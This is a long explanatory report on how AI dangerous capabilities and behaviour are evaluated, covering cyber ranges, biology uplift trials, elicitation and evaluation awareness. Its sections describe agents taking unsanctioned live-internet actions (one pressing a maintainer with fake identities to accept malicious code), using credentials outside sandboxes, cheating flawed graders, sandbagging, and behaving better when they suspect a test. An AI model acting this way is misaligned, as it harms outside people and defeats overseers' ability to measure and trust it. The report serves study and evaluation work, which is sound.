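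AISI keeps the token limit because it makes old and new models comparable. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI reports the budget alongside its results. For example, it estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated that 80% time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Recent models benefit most from bigger budgets, so results under the limit probably understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

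On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. The strongest models were still completing more steps of The Last Ones, on average, when they reached that limit, and AISI expects they would have got further with more tokens. Three complete solutions in ten attempts is therefore a minimum for what Mythos Preview could do on that range.

A time limit could have greatly lowered the success rates on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours, so at least six runs took that long or longer. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, the model's success rate would have dropped from 100% to at most 45%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so its success rate would have been zero with a five-hour limit.

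A tester can plot progress against tokens spent to see whether an agent stopped making progress or ran out of budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the agent ran out of budget and its score is only a lower limit. If the second half of the budget added nothing, the agent may have reached its own limit, but a plateau in a single run is weak evidence. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle with every 10 million tokens, it will still be stuck after 100 million tokens in 60% of runs. The chance that ten such runs all end at the obstacle is under 1%, so a plateau shared by ten runs is much stronger evidence.

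The curve should also follow the same runs from start to finish. For several models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If those five happened to be better or worse than the rest, the average would rise or fall abruptly at 10 million tokens without any change in the agents.

Recording how each failed run ended helps testers distinguish an agent that was still making progress when its tokens ran out from one that gave up or kept repeating itself. A tester can then give a few of the unfinished runs double the budget. This is cheap compared with building a range. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. The extra runs are most worthwhile where missing an ability would do more harm than a false alarm, as with dangerous biological knowledge.

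### Networks with nobody watching

A cyber range that is easier than a real network can overstate a model's ability, and a large budget doesn't correct this. The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize agents for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access to them.

An agent can retry as often as its budget allows when there are no alarms, but on a defended network each extra attempt could get it caught. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of triggering a response that ends the attack. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts would get through 32 steps about 18% of the time. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts would need about 64 attempts and get through about 4% of the time. With no defenders and enough tokens, both would score 100%, so an undefended range also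 doesn't distinguish a careful agent from a clumsy one.

Zero Energy follows many good security practices, but it had no security team watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. The result is still strong evidence of hacking ability, since the models found routes that nobody had planted. AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. The result is weaker evidence that the models could stay unnoticed for the 15 or 40 hours they typically needed.

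Irregular tested evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% to Sol's 51%, although Astra was better at the attacks themselves. Astra also did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. So its gain over Sol on Zero Energy probably overstates how much more dangerous it is to a company with good monitoring.

The robotics security company Alias Robotics tested attackers against an active defender, an automated system that closed ports and changed rules during the attack. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company has an interest in showing that automated defence works, and the wide range mainly shows that the details of the defence matter. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests in general, and AISI said in the spring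 that it planned to do so.

Simulated networks can also be harder to attack than real ones in one respect. Many real attacks begin by deceiving an employee, which an agent can't do in a simulation without people.

### Agents that acted outside the test

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge, using seven models and two ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

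Nine of the ten runs came from Claude Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 attempts (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)), but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Such reuse can also distort capability results, because an agent may succeed by using another's work. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on an earlier model's progress. Between runs, testers need to reset everything an agent can reach, which is impossible on the open internet.

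A misconfigured prompt contributed to the incident by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often assumed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

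AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen, and revised how it designs tests and their environments. It had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

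The limits on internet access may make the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed access so that agents could download the tools a human attacker would use. If the new controls block a tool, an agent may fail for a reason that would not stop a real attacker, which is a false negative. AISI could keep copies of common tools inside the range, but it can't copy everything an attacker might look up. Strong models may be affected less than weak ones, since the Astra models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy.

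Testers could measure how much realism the new controls remove by rerunning older, less risky models on The Last Ones and comparing the results with their earlier scores. A model might score lower because it lost a tool that a real attacker would have, or because it could no longer search for published solutions. Testers would have to read the transcripts to tell which.

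## Tests for dangerous biological ability, where a miss costs more than a false alarm

Developers can test a model's cyber ability by letting an agent carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so developers test pieces of the relevant knowledge and skill, then judge how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because its tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, though they had not shown one.

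Under the policy in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needs stricter safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needs them if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below that level. The safeguards include software that blocks a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that when a risk like this is unclear, "we want to bias towards caution".

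### How the tests of Claude Opus 4 came out

A test can rule out a dangerous ability if it measures a skill that any dangerous model would need. A model that fails, after a serious effort to help it pass, is probably not dangerous. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes other skills too. Showing that it is dangerous requires a test much closer to the real task, usually a trial in which people work with the model.

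Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes both kinds of test. It also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time.

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' written plans | more than 2.8 times the control group's score | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | cleared below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 83% | 55% |
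| Long virology task 2 | cleared below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 72% | 64% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| Questions on biological weapons | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the first test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable, so Opus 4 passed, but by an uncomfortably small margin, since a control average of 22% would have raised the ratio to 2.9. Anthropic had also decided that a ratio of five would show significant additional risk. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only four, so the trial could not have shown significant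 additional risk by that measure.

Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic ruled out the dangerous level for Sonnet 4, even though the model scored above the 50% threshold on both long tasks and above the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic therefore used the thresholds to guide its judgment, not as automatic cutoffs. A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether such tests capture what an amateur could do with a model's help.

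### A virology test that experts mostly fail

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, is the best-known written test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

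The strict marking makes the gap look wider than it is. Suppose a question has six statements and the judgments are independent. Someone who judges 78% of the statements correctly will get 23% of such questions right, and someone who judges 91% correctly will get 57%. The model is still better than the experts, but by less than the two-and-a-half-fold difference in scores suggests.

VCT scores from different developers may not be comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that need an image, while OpenAI uses a set of 322. The Beam report also says VCT measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

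Anthropic called VCT saturated in May 2025 because even the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the expert average. Scores were still far from 100%, so the test could distinguish between models. But once every new model passed, the test could no longer rule out dangerous ability in any of them.

### From written answers to the laboratory

Several steps separate a correct answer from a finished weapon. A model may answer an expert's question well but be little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Even with good advice, the novice may lack the manual skill to follow it or be unable to get the materials.

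*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests whether models help novices with written and programming tasks. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, compared with over 17% for those who also had models. The paper reports a 4.16-fold gain (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be a ratio of odds, since the share of right answers rose about 3.4 times. On a long virology task, the group with models did no better, scoring 53% to the control group's 58%, so some of the benefit can disappear even before laboratory work begins.

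In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus, using a harmless one. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 people also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the developers' safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

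*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. No single task showed a significant difference. The closest was growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. A pooled analysis that the team added afterwards estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

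This result is compatible with high written scores because experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong details for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

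Improving success at one step also barely raises the share of people who complete the whole sequence if another step stops nearly everybody. Suppose the models had raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else. The share completing the sequence would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one more person in a group of 77.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to tell a useless model from a fairly helpful one. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. The trial did not find that effect, but it did not exclude it either, because the interval they found includes 2.15.

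If the group with model access had had ten successes and the control group five, a difference at least that large would have arisen by chance about one time in seven. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Measuring something that more participants achieve, such as how many steps they complete, would be easier than recruiting that many people.

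The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, since a tenfold increase in success would almost certainly have shown up. But it tested only the models of mid-2025, used by people with four hours of training in them. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for advice. A determined attacker might get more out of a model, though the participants had a fully equipped laboratory that an attacker would have to build. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

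### Giving the model a proper chance to succeed

Ruling out an ability depends on good elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by cause. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix would remove them on almost any task. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, a bug cuts off its instructions, or the model gives up with most of its budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task would cause problems on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one.

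METR recommends improving the model's prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then running the model on separate test tasks. If a test run fails for a spurious reason, testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success, but they leave real failures as they are. If the score drops after researchers exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as a sign that somebody is gaming the evaluation. When it wrote the guidelines, METR had not done a full evaluation this way, and it described its categories as informed guesses.

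Better tools alone can greatly raise a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Further training can recover abilities that prompts and tools don't bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with password-locked models, which they trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They therefore knew what ability was hidden in each model. Without the password, training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had no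 demonstrations, training the model using only scores for its answers often worked too.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can reveal hidden ability, but the researchers had hidden it themselves, and an ability hidden in another way may be harder to recover. Rewarding good answers also works only if the model sometimes produces them, and good demonstrations may not exist for a task that no human can do. A model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, might also resist the training. METR suggests using password-locked models to check a tester's whole procedure, since a procedure that misses an ability the tester knows is there can't be trusted to find others.

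Testers also need to allow for a model becoming more capable after they test it. Users find better prompts and tools after a release, and anyone who steals a model can train it further. METR asks testers to declare that their safety margin covers these gains. Ideally, METR would also have another team try to beat their score afterwards.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, so some doubt always remains. But a decision about safeguards doesn't require certainty, only a low enough probability that the tests missed a dangerous ability.

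### How low a probability is low enough

Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, which here means restricting a harmless model, and C_FN the cost of a miss, which means releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards. Adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving them out has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Adding them is cheaper when

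*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act as if the ability is present whenever its probability is above 1/20, or 5%, even if the model is probably harmless.

A model can therefore pass a test and still need safeguards. Suppose testers put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 30% before testing. Their test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and wrongly flags a harmless model 20% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 9.7%, which is still above the threshold. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 95%, a negative result would lower the probability to 2.6%, and the developer could leave the safeguards out.

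A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to succeed occasionally, and the number of failures can be used to calculate how high its success rate could plausibly be. If the true success rate is *s*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The largest *s* for which this chance is still at least 5% is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 failures in 60 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 5%.

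This 5% is an upper bound on how often an attempt succeeds, while the 5% in the decision rule is the probability that the model is dangerous, so 60 failures are not enough to make the decision. A 5% success rate may itself be dangerous, since someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also requires independent attempts, and repeated runs of one task are usually not independent. It does not cover what the model might do with better tools.

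Small trials leave far more uncertainty. In Anthropic's planning trial, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. But only eight to ten people used Opus 4, so the upper bound on the share who could have written a plan without a critical failure is between 26% and 31%.

### Saturated tests and the reports of 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was using four tests of whether a model could help a novice produce a known biological threat. It set a threshold for each test based on how human experts performed.

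| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Little-known practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would otherwise appear to lack the knowledge. Astra passes the third test under this rule, but would not if refusals counted as wrong. Its scores correspond to 38 right answers out of 60 and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Leaving out those 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

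OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It treated Astra as having "High" biological ability as a precaution, and said laboratory trials might change this conclusion. Only the test on published methods still suggested that Astra's ability was below "High".

OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the higher "Critical" level, which covers help for experts developing new threats, and added three based on unpublished experiments. In one retired test, some versions of the model inferred from a setting's name that each problem had exactly one right answer. The other compared the model's designs with another program's predictions, so a model could score well by copying that program's mistakes. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, but OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 experts.

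Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still uses VCT and compares scores with the same expert average. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. With the older version of Anthropic's test software, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%. VCT is no longer much use for comparing these models, because a software update can change their ranking.

Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can get around the safety checks of companies that sell DNA, after finding that the grader might reject some valid designs and accept others that would not work. Counting the critical errors people make may stay informative for longer. The summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that people in an earlier virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6.

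Anthropic tests for its higher level, which concerns new weapons, mainly by having experts try to use the model for dangerous work. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached that level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, mainly because the model rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. The experts disagreed about how helpful Mythos 5.1 was. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

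To avoid refusals, most of this work used a version of the model without the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat worse at the things that counted against the model, so removing one cause of false negatives may have introduced another. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the company for consulting so few experts and for the lack of an independent check. It also estimates that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources.

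### Whether "cannot rule out" makes every model dangerous

Critics can fairly object that some doubt always remains, so a developer who acts on everything it cannot rule out will end up treating every model as dangerous. A warning that applies to every leading model doesn't help anyone choose between them. The record since 2025 gives this objection some support. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it might remove the safeguards if further testing cleared the model. Sixteen months later, it still had difficulty telling whether its newest models had crossed the same threshold, and treated them as if they had. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI announced a precautionary "High" rating in 2025 without definitive evidence, and Astra's rating in 2026 was also precautionary.

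The precautionary rule has not led to a higher rating for every model, though. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, and both companies have continued to judge their models below the higher level. A precautionary rating can also turn out to be right. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber ability, and in September it concluded that Astra had that ability.

The objection is strongest where a miss is judged so harmful that no affordable test could change the decision. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01%, and the developer may as well skip the tests and add the safeguards. The harm from a false alarm then matters more than the accuracy of the test. In biology, that harm falls on researchers whose legitimate questions go unanswered. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic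 cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Developers can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by letting vetted researchers past the safeguards. Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on the public Fable 5.2 in November, but biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Halving the harm from a false alarm lowers the threshold in the earlier example from 5% to 2.6%, so developers can justify acting on weaker evidence when the safeguards do less harm.

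The Active Site trial's results are compatible with both no benefit to novices and a doubling of their success, so they do not settle whether the Opus 4 decision was a false alarm. A larger trial could narrow that range, but it would affect the decision only if Anthropic had said beforehand how small the benefit must be for it to remove the safeguards.

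## Behaviour tests that the model recognises

Developers test how a model behaves as well as whether it has dangerous abilities. They often invent a scene, such as an office network where an agent finds someone else's password, and record what the model does. If the model works out that the scene is a test, it may act differently than it would in real use.

At first, models rarely said that they might be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalls an early model that said so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Training meant to make OpenAI's o3 behave better then at least doubled how often o3 said it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that reasoning about grading and oversight grew during training, in capability tests and games as well as in behaviour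 tests.

### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, often recognised that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) quotes it telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The simplest measure of this is the share of runs in which a model mentions that it may be in a test. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts that share at 58% for Sonnet 4.5, up from 22% for the older Opus 4.1.

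In early 2026, Apollo found Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that Apollo declined to assess the model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Apollo's decision as a practical consequence of test awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so the count can go up without the model becoming much more suspicious. The count can also be too low, because Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that in about 29% of behaviour tests the model considered that it might be in a test without writing this down. For the later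 Mythos 5, Anthropic called the awareness "significant, and not always verbalized" and introduced more detailed measurements.

In November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test. These results come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

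This uncertainty affects how to read one of Anthropic's best results. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Some of that improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting that it was being tested. But Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% and voiced suspicion less often, so a model can reach a similarly low rate without voicing suspicion as often as Mythos 5.2 did.

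### How suspicion produces both errors

Let *q* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test. Let *s* be its rate of misconduct when it suspects one, and *n* its rate when it does not. Then

measured misconduct = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*n*

The table applies this to three invented models.

| Model | Misconduct when suspicious (*s*) | Misconduct otherwise (*n*) | Measured if *q* = 20% | Measured if *q* = 96% |
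|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better in tests | 1% | 10% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Treats tests as fiction | 20% | 2% | 5.6% | 19.3% |
| Behaves the same everywhere | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the models rarely suspect they are being tested in real use, their rate of misconduct there will be close to *n*. At *q* = 96%, the test therefore gives a false negative for the model that behaves better in tests and a false positive for the model that treats tests as fiction. Measured misconduct could also fall from 8.2% to 1.4% between two models that behave equally badly in real use.

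Models sometimes take a test scenario for fiction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Chow also reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that a model may behave carelessly in a test because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment.

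Misconduct in a scene the model thinks is made up is a false alarm only if the model can recognise real situations. During AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 assumed for poor reasons that its targets were simulated, when some were on the live internet. If a model makes that mistake in real use, it may act as recklessly as it did in the made-up scene.

Discarding the runs in which the model voices suspicion doesn't solve the problem. If it does so in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 remain. Even with no misconduct in those 40, the 95% upper bound on its misconduct rate is about 7%. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the 40 without saying so, and they probably come from the mildest scenes, which give it the least reason to be suspicious.

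### What a model mentions and what it can recognise

OpenAI compared three measures of test awareness on its model GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). For the first, a separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

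| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could recognise almost every test when asked, but usually did not mention it unprompted. A low rate of voiced suspicion is therefore poor evidence that a test is realistic. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

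The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI points out that Sol may have been less aware of being tested, or only less likely to say so. On OpenAI's own tests, Sol reasoned about grading and oversight slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did.

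Voiced suspicion may also have little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found only a limited effect. It also cites an earlier study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under different conditions. To find out whether suspicion affects a particular model, researchers have to change the level of suspicion and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

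### Reducing suspicion from the inside

One way to do this is to alter the model's internal activity. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. Researchers can compare these numbers when the model reads tests and when it reads ordinary conversations, and use the difference as a direction for "this is a test". If *h* is the model's activity at some point and *v* is that direction, scaled to length one, a simple version of the method replaces *h* with

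*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This removes the part of the activity that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged.

In a related intervention on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal features (patterns of activity linked to a recognisable idea) that had grown during training, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content. According to Longterm Wiki, this cut how often the model said it was being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised its rate of misconduct from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original 0% was therefore probably too favourable, although the model still behaved well in at least 91% of cases.

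An experiment on Opus 4.6 gave a similar result with a better control. Anthropic reports suppressing a direction that contrasted testing with conversation, in a system card passage that appears in a discussion thread started by Ivanov. The model's outputs then expressed less suspicion of being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more often. It misbehaved more than an unaltered Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model can't easily explain the change.

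A suppressed direction may represent more than one concept. If it responds to fake or suspicious content, suppressing it could make the model less wary of real fraud and less aware of tests. Researchers could check by suppressing the same direction while the model handles harmful requests from real conversations. If the model refuses fewer of those too, the extra misconduct in the test is weaker evidence that it had behaved well because it recognised the test. A commenter in the same thread also argued that Anthropic greatly underestimated how much test awareness models have without voicing it. If so, suppressing one direction may leave much of that awareness in place.

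### More realistic scenes and replayed conversations

Testers can also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated behaviour tests, has one model create scenarios for another. Its second version added a classifier that checks whether the scenarios are realistic, which reduced awareness of being tested by 47%, according to Longterm Wiki. With the same reduction, a model that voices suspicion in 58% of runs would still do so in about 31%.

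Tests that replay real conversations are more realistic still, because the user's messages are genuine. Williams and colleagues took conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct. After release, they graded real traffic in the same way to check how well the replayed conversations had predicted the model's misconduct. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

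Replays predicted changes in behaviour better than OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misconduct rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts in seven. But for GPT-5.4 overall, replays were not significantly better than a forecast of no change, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

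One forecast badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product, so matching awareness rates don't guarantee an accurate forecast.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, so OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real record from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original records, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

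Replays also reveal little about rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million. A new kind of use may not appear in old conversations.

Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024. The replays were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public conversations can therefore support only a rough comparison.

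### When the model guesses the wrong test

A model that recognises a test may still misunderstand its purpose. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

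The test scenes may have been harder than the real situations, so the comparison alone doesn't show that wrong guesses caused the gap. Hsu and Arnesen got better evidence from an experiment. Telling the agents only that they were in a test did not change their performance significantly. Telling them the correct purpose of the test improved it substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose made it substantially worse. But stating the correct purpose also hints at the right answer, so the improved score may not show how the agents normally behave.

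This may explain why one added line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's experiment, since the line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test was for. The line had little effect on the model's predecessor, so models probably also differ in whether they act on such information. peralice then gave Fable 5.2 a programming task that had a flawed grader but wasn't designed as a trap, and the model cheated. A single task is little evidence, but it suggests that the model's very low cheating rates on obvious traps were partly false negatives.

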